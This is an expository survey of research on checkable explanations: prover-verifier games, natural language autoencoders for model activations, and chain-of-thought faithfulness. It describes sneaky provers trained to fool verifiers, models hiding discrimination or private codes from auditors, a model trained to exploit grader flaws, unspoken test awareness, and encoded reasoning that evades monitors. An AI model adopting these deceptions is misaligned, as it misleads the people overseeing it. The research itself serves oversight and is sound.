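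A weak Morgana causes the opposite problem, because soundness looks good when the opponent fails to find the code. If α in the numerical example were 0.02 instead of 0.5, the bound would fall from 87% to 27%, which is too low to be useful.

Giving Morgana the same algorithm as Merlin may not be enough to ensure informative features. In another of the paper's examples, each picture in class A has exactly k coloured pixels, whose values add up to a fixed sum. For each of these pictures, class B has one that contains the same k pixels among many other coloured pixels. Merlin sends all the coloured pixels for class A and any k + 1 coloured pixels for class B. Arthur checks the sum and the count, and is always right. The features for class A are uninformative, because each also appears in a class B picture. But to fool Arthur with one of them, Morgana, unlike Merlin, must search a class B picture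 for k pixels with the right sum. This is a version of the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard.

### Tests of Merlin and Morgana

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether Merlin could hide discrimination. They used census records to simulate an employer who accepts only men, and penalised Merlin for showing the applicant's sex. Merlin could send Arthur one feature per applicant. Without a soundness requirement, Merlin sent "education" for men and "hours per week" for women, and Arthur inferred the applicant's sex from the choice of feature. When training also required soundness of at least 90%, Merlin showed the sex despite the penalty. A larger penalty made Merlin hide it again, but accuracy then fell to 45%, too low for the discrimination to work.

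The researchers had removed marital status and family relationship from these records because both correlate strongly with sex. When they restored the two features, Merlin conveyed the sex with 71% accuracy, mostly through "relationship". The opponent can't prevent this, because the feature does predict sex. The explanation at least shows an auditor which feature the decision used.

On pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision was never below the bound, assuming moderate values for κ and α. The bound was close to the measured precision when Merlin could show many pixels and far below it when Merlin could show only a few. The images were small and simple enough to measure precision directly, and the results may not carry over to more complex data.

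Morgana was also difficult to train as a neural network. When Arthur was hard to fool, Morgana had little to learn from and diverged. If Arthur later became vulnerable again, Morgana was slow to find the weakness. A search procedure that starts over on each image found such weaknesses at once. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) moves the game from pixels to concepts, and keeps a rejection option so that training never pushes Arthur to be confidently wrong. A short list of concepts also leaves fewer possible features, which should lower the limit on κ.

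### A prover that always argues for "yes"

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses one prover as both helper and opponent. The prover is trained to make the verifier answer "yes" to every yes/no question, while the verifier is trained to answer correctly. The prover therefore helps the verifier when the correct answer is "yes" and misleads it when the correct answer is "no".

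Whether this produces trustworthy proofs depends on who commits to a strategy first:

- If the prover commits first, the verifier will use any information in its messages to answer "no" whenever that is correct. The prover does best to send messages that reveal nothing.
- If the verifier sees the question before committing, it can fix the correct answer in advance and needs no proof.
- If both commit at once, they may reach a sound protocol, but they can also settle on one where the verifier ignores the prover.
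- If the verifier commits first and the question comes afterwards, every equilibrium is complete and sound. The verifier has to choose a rule that works even against the most misleading reply.

Only the last arrangement guarantees a good equilibrium, but computing how the prover will respond to each change in the verifier takes a lot of computation. Anil and colleagues therefore trained the two in alternation, then tested the result by freezing the verifier and either training the prover further or optimising individual messages directly. This test also exposes private codes. A verifier may be accurate in training because it has learned to rely on a quirk of the prover's messages that correlates with the answer, and once the verifier is frozen, the prover can learn to fake that quirk.

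In one task, the verifier had to determine the colour of a small plus sign in a 10 × 10 image but could look at only part of it. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus. When the answer was "no", it sent those of the most misleading patch instead. The frozen verifier had a precision of 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against optimised messages, so almost none of its "yes" answers were wrong. For a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover, the paper reports 0. (That can't be precision in the usual sense, since this verifier also accepted every true case. It probably means that the verifier accepted every false case as well.)

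*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) extends the framework to several new protocols and tests them on a graph problem and on checking code with language models.

### Helpful and sneaky solutions to school mathematics

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models from the GPT-4 family. A large prover writes solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller verifier scores how likely they are to be correct. A prompt tells the prover either to be helpful and write correct solutions that convince the verifier, or to be sneaky and write convincing solutions with a wrong answer.

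Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct from incorrect solutions, using a mixture from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to convince this verifier through reinforcement learning.
3. Both models return to their starting weights, and the new solutions join the verifier's training data.

The researchers subtract the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score to get v. If v is positive, the reward is v when the solution fits the role and −v when it doesn't. If v is zero or negative, the reward is −1, even if the solution fits the role.

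Early sneaky solutions were often absurd. One answered a question about unsold lemonade by discussing the meaning of the word "lemonade". By round 3, the errors were smaller. In a problem about painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon, the solution gave 1150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875 and so rounded up to four gallons instead of three. Every later step followed correctly.

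This is the hardest case for the approach, because a wrong solution can imitate nearly all of the evidence for a correct one. The verifier has to find the one step that fails. Sneaky provers generally needed more training to fool it in later rounds. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained exploitable until round 4. After the initial round, those with a hundredth withstood all three kinds of attack for the 8,000 training steps allowed.

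The two roles can also create a code by accident. Helpful solutions are mostly correct and sneaky ones mostly wrong, so a verifier can score well by recognising the writing style without checking the mathematics. A very small classifier could tell the two styles apart almost perfectly at the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last. When Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that prioritised fitting the role over being convincing, the styles stayed easy to distinguish and the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. An opponent therefore helps only if its reward encourages it to copy the other side's style.

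### Human checkers and the cost in accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. They gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgements, after excluding four people who did no better than chance.

When training rewarded only correct answers, the solutions grew long and eventually became largely unintelligible. People judged them less accurately and more slowly. In the game, people got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and were correct much more often.

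People also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors. That result comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it.

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026) report accuracies of 60% and 80%, respectively, in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. The size of the verifier also matters. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. When it was as large as the prover, accuracy was high, but the verifier did not become more robust and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though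 they may also have chosen poor training settings.

Kim and Lee avoid the tax by dividing the prover's work. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator must then rewrite the solution so that the verifier can check it, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator, which knows the correct answer, argues for a wrong one. In their tests with smaller models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, the translated solutions 56.9% and an ordinary prover 22.3%. The ordinary prover may have done worse partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

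They call a translator "faithful" if it keeps the solver's answer, which is a much weaker requirement than showing how the solver found it. Kirchner and colleagues draw the same distinction. A legible solution lets someone check whether the answer is right, regardless of how the model reached it. That may be enough for a mathematics problem, but not for someone who wants to dispute a decision.

Training in these games also requires known correct answers, to tell which prover is misleading the verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tests newer models without training them for the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the correct answers to hard science questions and told to defend a wrong answer over up to 12 rounds. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which did not know about the deception, accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. When Sonnet was also told that the verifier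 was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 of 198 runs. These low rates may partly reflect what Haiku already knew about the questions. Sonnet also had no chance to learn Haiku's weaknesses, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky provers learned their verifier's weaknesses over thousands of training steps.

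## Descriptions of activations written for a co-trained reader

Prover-verifier games need known correct answers, but nobody has these for what a language model represents internally. As the model processes text, each layer turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an *activation*, which has 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. An activation reflects much of what the model has computed so far, but people can't read it.

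In the Anthropic paper *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to describe activations in English and another to rebuild them from the description. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then restores the input from that code, which here is English text. Training needs no correct descriptions, because the score comes from comparing the rebuilt activation with the original.

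### From an activation to text and back

The explainer and the reader both start as copies of the *target model*, the model being explained. The explainer, which the developers call an activation verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where a word's vector would normally go. It then writes a few short paragraphs. The reader, or activation reconstructor, has only the target model's layers up to the one the activation came from. It receives only the explainer's text and outputs a vector.

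Write h for the activation, z for the description and R(z) for the reader's reconstruction. Training minimises

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

over many activations and the descriptions that the explainer samples for them. The developers scale all activations to length 1, so only their direction matters.

Each training step updates both parts:

- The reader learns by ordinary regression. Given a description, it moves its output closer to the original activation.
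- The explainer learns by reinforcement learning, with −‖h − R(z)‖² as its reward. For the open models, it samples several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

Suppose three descriptions of one activation lead to squared errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Training makes the first description more likely and the third less likely, whether or not either is true.

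The developers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reader that ignored the text and always output h̄ would score 0, and a perfect reader would score 1. If always outputting h̄ gives an error of 0.5 and the trained reader's error is 0.15, FVE is 0.7.

The round trip resembles CycleGAN's, with English text in place of the street map. Denamganaï's relabelling proof also applies here, so FVE can't show whether the words keep their ordinary meanings.

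### What keeps the text in English

No term in the loss rewards English, and the text is long enough to contain a code. The released explainers write up to 150 tokens per activation (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026, *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*). If each token could be any of the roughly 150,000 in Qwen's vocabulary, one description could carry about 2,600 bits.

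At first, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues simply trained two copies of the target model. The explainer had never received an activation in place of a word, and it wrote nonsense. In some early runs, the text became garbled while FVE went up. The reader could evidently use text that people couldn't understand, which makes the text a private code.

They therefore introduced a *warm start*. They cut off snippets of text at random points and recorded the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote a short analysis of each snippet, guessing what a language model would be "thinking about" as it predicted the next words. The explainer learned to write Claude's analysis from the activation, and the reader learned to produce the activation from the analysis. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 before any joint training. Claude saw only the text, so the explainer was first trained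 on guesses about the activation. The explanations kept the style of Claude's analyses, short paragraphs with headings, through the rest of training.

Joint training also includes a penalty for drifting away from this starting point. In simplified form, the explainer's reward becomes

reward = −‖h − R(z)‖² − β × KL(explainer now ‖ explainer after warm start)

KL measures how far the explainer's probabilities for the next token have moved. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe this as a trade-off between reconstruction and the initial writing style. (The developers also apply a logarithm to the error, and their informal tests suggest that the text reads better without it.)

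With the warm start and the penalty, FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8 and the text stayed readable, though its quality declined steadily. Both techniques guard against the language drift that Lee and colleagues found in their two translators.

They probably protect against some false statements better than others. Suppose the target model is reading a story set in a forest. If the warm-started explainer would almost certainly write "forest" for this activation, switching to "market" incurs a large penalty. If it would instead give a dozen places similar probabilities, the penalty for "market" is about as small as for any other place, and joint training can use the place name to encode something else.

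Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by rewriting the descriptions before the reader received them. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Making the text more coherent or cutting it to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but those changes also remove information. They conclude that there is little evidence of a code, but expect that enough further training would eventually produce one.

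These tests are good at finding codes in word order or the choice of synonyms, but they would miss a code in the claims themselves. If "market" has come to stand for "forest", a paraphrase or a French translation will still mention a market.

### What auditors have learned from the descriptions

The developers mainly argue that the descriptions are useful. They compared descriptions from different stages of training on five tasks where they knew what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores improved for all three Claude models they tried, although some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6 on one classification task. A language model given the original text would probably do well on these tasks too, so the results mainly show that later descriptions are more informative than earlier ones.

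The case studies are more persuasive because the researchers checked the descriptions against other evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as though the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This prompted the researchers to search for faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

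In another case, Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed rabbits to mice in the description of its activation, ran both versions through the reader, and added the difference between the outputs to the activation. The model then switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This shows that the text and the activation are connected in a way that affects behaviour. Šekrst and Geld point out that it shows less about the original state, since the added vector carries the content of the edit.

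The developers also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the models that grade AI answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An auditing agent with access to the descriptions could identify this motive without searching the training data. Agents with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a learned dictionary of features, could not do this reliably. But the descriptions did not help when the agent could search just the pretraining documents, which discussed the flaws openly.

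The most important use of these descriptions in safety testing is finding out whether a model suspects a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 descriptions from each transcript and counted the transcript if any description indicated such a suspicion. The rate was 4% for ordinary coding sessions. It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use but argue that it needn't be a belief about being tested. A state that merely responds to artificial-sounding prompts would change in the same way.

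Other groups have found evidence that the words in the descriptions often have their ordinary meanings. Torrielli and colleagues used models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", "ship" or "snow", without ever saying it. They applied the released explainers without further training. At positions where the models had read identical text containing none of the secret words, the descriptions named the right secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's secret word at most 2.8% of the time. The explainer can't have inferred the word from the text, because the same text led to three different answers. A reader also didn't need to be trained with this explainer to understand the descriptions.

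In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described the difference between the activations of each secret-keeping model and those of its original model. These descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions contain information that the target model can't report when asked. They had Qwen3-8B guess a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of a student writing in English. The model did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself for almost all 32 ways of asking.

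They also found that more training doesn't always help. All their test scores rose sharply during the first 100 training iterations. After that, the scores for historical period and for naming the method behind a mathematical answer fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. Their explanation is that an explainer with limited space will drop information that matters to auditors if other information is more useful to its reader.

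An explainer can help its reader by copying the input. Bazzani and Mossing gave one explainer the activations at 12 consecutive positions and had its reader rebuild the last activation. On average, the explainer's longest verbatim quotation was 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard explainer. A reader trained on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, while this explainer and its reader reached about 0.8. A high FVE can therefore partly reflect quotation, which gives an auditor no information beyond the transcript.

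### False claims that still rebuild the activation

The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text didn't name. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's general theme were plausible, compared with only 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about finer details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to look for claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, since these are more likely to be true.

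They also checked whether the reader could expose false claims. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

An experiment from August 2026, which Denamganaï cites, shows that reconstruction depends little on whether the explanations are true. The researchers trained explainers for Qwen2.5-7B in two ways that differed only in the warm start. One warm start was normal. For the other, they instructed Claude to write statements that were related to the text but false. For an announcement of a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

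| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after training | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's normal guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Joint training nearly closed the gap in reconstruction but not the gap in truthfulness. It also made the normal explainer's explanations less truthful than they had been after its warm start.

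False descriptions probably worked so well for two reasons. First, Claude usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, even when it invented the rest, and that word matters a great deal for rebuilding the activation. An explainer whose warm start used only the final paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false statements may have followed a pattern. If texts about crafts tend to produce claims about fishing villages, the reader can learn to infer crafts from fishing villages, and the descriptions would then work as a code. The experiment can't show how much each reason contributed because it didn't include an independent reader.

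In a side experiment, the researchers ended every warm-start description with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Joint training removed the sentence within the first 100 of 780 iterations. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without giving the reader any information. False statements that vary with the activation can be informative, so there is no similar pressure to drop them.

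Reconstruction is also a poor guide to truth when comparing models. The explainer for Opus 4.6 had an FVE of 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen explainer in the experiment, but many more of its claims were plausible.

### Flipping one claim, then changing the reader

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, developed a test for codes in the claims themselves. It changes a single claim in a description, such as "forest" to "harbour", and measures how much worse the reconstruction gets:

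drop = score(original description) − score(description with one claim changed)

The score is 0 when the reconstruction is no closer to the right activation than to a random one, and 1 when it is perfect. Dingeto calls a claim *grounded* if the drop exceeds a small threshold. Claims that are grounded but false are suspicious, because the reader relies on them for something other than their English meaning.

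Dingeto trained small language models on 120,000 stories made from templates in order to know exactly what is true. In one set of stories, a named character visits a place with an object, then does an activity and finds something. The activation comes from a point after the object and before the activity, so it can't contain the activity or the ending. The explainer first learned from correct descriptions and then trained jointly with its reader.

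In a typical case, the story was about Mia, who was in a forest with a compass and later juggled and found a bead. The explainer wrote that she was at the market with a mirror and later painted and found a shell. This description scored 0.94.

| Detail | Truth | Description | Drop when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
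| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reader depends on "market", "mirror" and "paint", all of which are false, and barely uses the name, which is the only true detail. "Paint" is the clearest example, because the activity hadn't happened yet when Dingeto recorded the activation. The explainer must be using the word to convey something else.

A grounded false claim might be an ordinary mistake that any reader would interpret the same way. To rule this out, Dingeto replaced the co-trained reader with one that had never been trained on this explainer's outputs, much as EVAL-X replaces the co-trained reader of a highlighting model. For the kinds of detail that carried codes, the share of false claims that were grounded fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop wasn't just due to the new reader being worse overall. A second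 independent reader, trained on differently worded descriptions, gave almost the same result.

Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs, three on the stories about places and objects and two on stories about a marketplace. So a warm start on correct descriptions doesn't reliably prevent them. They formed without an adversary or any reward for secrecy.

The setting makes codes easy to form. Every description follows the same pattern, with a fixed set of words for each detail, and the small models have lost some of the information about the place and the object by the time Dingeto records the activation. The explainer still has to name a place, so it can use a wrong name to encode something else. An explainer for a large model can instead write about whatever the activation contains.

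### Released explainers convey the gist

Dingeto ran the same claim-flipping test on the released explainer for Qwen2.5-7B and found a different problem. The explainer's descriptions of web text scored 0.84, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. The true share may be higher, because in a check the test detected only 28% of the topics that the activation was known to contain.

Changing the whole description in different ways shows what the score depends on:

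| Change to the description | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Hide function words, such as "the" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Hide content words | 0.04 |

The reader needs the content words but not their exact form, so it is probably using the general meaning of the text. Most of the specific facts seem to be missing from the activation. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained directly on activations, recovered specific facts about a third as well as it recovered the gist. The explainer then fills in details that the activation doesn't contain. These added details make the descriptions unreliable, but they aren't evidence of a private code.

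Denamganaï tested directly whether the released explainers have private codes, using a task closer to what an auditor does. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, plus up to eight false versions that changed one or two claims. A conversation about a "reality-shifting" adventure might become one about time travel, for example. An evaluator then had to pick out the true account using only the description of one activation. Denamganaï also measured how often the evaluator succeeded with a description from an unrelated conversation, and reported how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the right description covered:

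gain = (score with right description − score with wrong description) / (1 − score with wrong description)

A language model that read the descriptions for Qwen scored 0.615 with the right ones and 0.563 with the wrong ones, a gain of 12%. For Gemma-3-12B, another open model, the gain was about 25%. With the transcript instead of a description, the gain was over 90%. The same evaluator was much better at telling which conversation a description came from, scoring 0.857 for Qwen. Šekrst and Geld draw the same distinction in a philosophical argument that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly explaining it.

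Denamganaï then compared two readers as evaluators. One had trained with the explainer, and the other came from the other model's autoencoder. Each reader turned the description and the candidate accounts into vectors and picked the account closest to the description. For Qwen's descriptions, the two readers' gains differed by only 0.3 percentage points, so there was no sign of a private code. For Gemma's, the co-trained reader gained 12.2 points more than the other reader, but this advantage reversed when Denamganaï paraphrased the true account, for reasons that remain unclear. Gemma's explainer and reader may therefore share some conventions about wording, but this can't explain why both systems have trouble with false details.

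The outsider may not be fully independent, since the same developers built both autoencoders with the same recipe. A convention that both pairs learned from Claude's warm-start texts would still work after the swap. Carmeli and colleagues found a similar problem between copies of the same language model.

An auditor could answer all of these questions from the transcript, without the descriptions. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether evaluators could tell from the descriptions if a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which can't be determined from the transcript. Rerunning the model without the hint showed whether it had. A probe could find this information in the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and evaluators that read them gained at most 8%. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, and neither longer training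 nor an improved explainer raised the score much after the first 100 iterations.

### Training the target model to keep content readable

If explainers invent details because the activation doesn't hold the real ones, training the explainer better may not help. Dingeto tried rewarding Qwen's explainer for grounded claims. The reward went up because the explainer learned to merge and rearrange its sentences in ways that raised its score, but the separate claim-flipping test showed no improvement. Dingeto also trained small target models to make their activations more like the reader's reconstructions. This removed information from the activations, since the easiest way to match an incomplete reconstruction is to drop whatever it lacks.

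Dingeto's own solution, RECAP, changes the target model in another way. While the model learns to predict text, small linear classifiers learn to read chosen facts from its activations. The model trains on both tasks:

loss = language-modelling loss + w × classifiers' loss

In the story experiments, the classifiers might have to recover the place and the object. The weight w sets how much this counts relative to predicting text. The classifiers work directly from the activation, so no text passes between them and the model. The correct answers come from the stories. To check the result, Dingeto discarded the classifiers and trained new probes.

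In all five runs with the small models, the new probes recovered the chosen facts perfectly, and prediction got worse by only 0.001 nats per token, which means the models gave the correct next token about 0.1% less probability. Dingeto then trained new explainers and readers on these models in the standard way. The explainers described the chosen facts correctly almost every time and used no codes. For the story about Mia, the new explainer wrote "forest" and "compass", and changing either word lowered the score by about 0.3. It still invented an ending, with an acorn instead of a bead, but the reader didn't rely on it.

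The explainer and its reader could still develop a code, because they communicate through text. Dingeto argues that codes can't form because the classifiers read the activation directly, but that applies only to the classifiers. The improvement more likely comes from the activation now clearly containing the forest. The explainer learns to write "forest" during its warm start, and joint training doesn't push it to replace a word that already works.

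Results with a real language model, the 160-million-parameter Pythia, support this more cautious reading. Dingeto chose 64 common content words and trained the model to keep track of which ones had occurred recently. The results were:

| | Ordinary model | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's ranking of words that occurred above words that didn't | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Words in the descriptions that had really occurred | 6% | 44% |
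| Share of grounded words minus share of true words | 0.42 | 0.33 |

In the first row, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. RECAP made the information easy for a probe to find, and the descriptions became much more truthful. But the reader still depended on many false words (last row). Larger readers and direct rewards for truth didn't make the explainer as accurate as the probe.

Dingeto therefore recommends using the probe to check the descriptions. In one test, an adversary replaced true words in a description with the false ones that harmed the reconstruction score least. The best replacements avoided about 87% of the loss that a random false word would cause, so the reconstruction score did little to reveal them. A probe still ranked true words above these false ones 95% of the time with RECAP, but did no better than chance without it.

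The protection covers only what developers include in the training. For 64 words that weren't included, RECAP gave the probe no advantage. This is a serious limitation for safety audits, where the most worrying content in a model's activations may be something nobody listed in advance, and where correct labels for training would be hard to obtain. RECAP also has to be part of the target model's training, so using it on a finished model requires training that model further.

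The effect fades when fine-tuning continues without the classifiers' loss. After 250 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the probe's ranking score had fallen from about 0.99 to 0.84, and after 2,000 steps it was close to the ordinary model's. Using the classifiers' loss on every tenth step preserved most of the benefit. Prediction loss increased by about 0.01 nats for 64 words, which was too small to distinguish from zero, but by 0.14 to 0.20 nats for 512 words.

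Even a successful probe shows only what the activation contains. When Dingeto altered the part of the activation that held a chosen fact, the model's behaviour hardly changed. The model can keep a fact readable for the classifiers without using it for anything else.

### A short reward for true claims

Bazzani and Mossing leave the target model alone and reward the explainer for accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 acts as a judge. It receives the original text, four ways in which Qwen3-8B might continue it, and a group of descriptions, and it gives each description a score s from 1 to 9. The explainer's reward then becomes

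reward = reconstruction reward + 0.0213 × (s − 5) / 4

Bazzani and Mossing scaled the added term to account for about half of the variation in the total reward, although the term looks tiny. The judge gives credit for specific, correct claims, penalizes false ones heavily, and gives almost no credit for vague ones.

An explainer trained with this kind of supervision throughout made fewer false claims, mainly by saying less. One text announced a Korean-language event at which the winner would receive Cornell gift cards. The ordinary explainer placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The supervised explainer described it accurately but not very helpfully, as an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting".

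They therefore applied the reward for only the last 50 iterations, after 500 iterations of normal training. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, while the descriptions became only slightly vaguer, with their vagueness rating rising from 3.2 to 3.6. Most other test scores stayed about the same. However, the explainers got worse at noticing concepts that the researchers had added to the model's activations, possibly because a judge given only the text would count a true report of such a concept as an error.

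The judge can check claims about the text and its likely continuation, but not claims about what the model believes or intends, so the scoring rules neither reward nor penalize claims of the second kind. Auditors care most about these claims, and they can't assume that an explainer that has become more accurate about the text is also more accurate about the model. The judge may even make invented beliefs harder to spot by reducing obvious errors about the text, which auditors often use as a warning sign.

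The reward also discourages codes based on false words, because the explainer loses points for writing "market" when the story takes place in a forest. But the explainer can still signal through which true claims it includes. It could mention the forest for one kind of activation and the compass for another, and the judge would give both descriptions full marks. Bazzani and Mossing didn't replace the co-trained reader with an independent one after the reward phase, so their results don't show whether this happened.

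## Chain of thought: one model as writer and reader

A language model that writes a *chain of thought*, the step-by-step text between the question and its final answer, is both explainer and reader. Models write this text mainly because it improves their answers, as *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) notes.

A model uses the same weights to write its reasoning and to produce an answer from it. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) therefore treats the model as sending messages to itself. Developers commonly train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, and each update changes both how the model writes and how it reads. Training reinforces a phrase that makes correct answers more likely, even if a person couldn't see why it helps.

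Chain of thought differs from the other systems in two ways. First, the model also has the question when it answers, so it can ignore its own reasoning. Second, the text starts as ordinary human language, because before reinforcement learning the model has learned to predict a huge amount of human writing, which requires using words much as people do. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, build on this argument to decide when reasoning text should count as interpretable. But the argument describes only the starting point, and Lee and colleagues' two translators also began with human language and drifted away from it.

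### Three ways reasoning text can mislead

Suppose a question states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model writes that 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 and answers 7.2%. The text is correct, but it could still mislead someone who wants to know how the model reached its answer:

- *Unused reasoning* has no effect on the answer. The model would have answered 7.2% without writing anything.
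- *Incomplete reasoning* omits a real influence. The prompt also contained a leaked answer key, and the model relied on it without mentioning it.
- *Encoded reasoning* has wording that carries information its meaning does not. The model writes "of those 30%" when it is leaning towards one answer and "among the 30%" when it is leaning towards another, and its later steps depend on the difference.

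Of these failures, only encoded reasoning uses a code. Each failure needs its own test, because a good result on one test doesn't rule out the other failures.

### Cutting the text short

Researchers look for unused reasoning by shortening or altering the text and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question, cut each one off after each sentence in turn, and asked for an answer each time. In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

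The scores below show how often the answer differed from the original, averaged over the points where the researchers cut or changed the text. A score of 0 means the answer never differed.

| Questions | Cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
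| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model depended heavily on its written reasoning for the algebra questions but hardly needed it for easy science questions. Accuracy is a poor measure of this dependence, since on the logic questions the reasoning often changed the answer but barely raised the score.

*LIFT* (2025) expresses the truncation test in probabilities. For a question q, an answer a and reasoning steps r₁ to rₙ, the score for step i is

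log p(a | q, r₁ … rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

If the answer has a probability of 0.9 with all the steps and 0.3 with only the first two, the score for step 3 is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. This score measures the combined effect of step 3 and all later steps.

A score near zero means that the remaining steps weren't needed to reach the answer, though they may still describe what the model computed internally. A high score rules out unused reasoning, but doesn't show whether the meaning or the wording mattered. Adding a mistake gives some evidence about which did. When Lanham and colleagues' mistake generator changed 24% to 20% in the television question, the model evidently used the altered number. It calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%.

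The extra text might also help just by giving the model more steps to compute. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots and found no gain in accuracy, which is evidence against this explanation for their model.

On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning also changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter one. These models are old, but the likely reason still applies. A model relies on written reasoning when a problem is too hard to solve without it, so a more capable model can answer more questions without relying on the text.

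### Inserting a hint

To find incomplete reasoning, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to the hinted option, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The best-known version is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), from Anthropic. It used six kinds of hint:

- the user's own opinion
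- an earlier answer attributed to the model
- a black square beside the correct option in a series of worked examples
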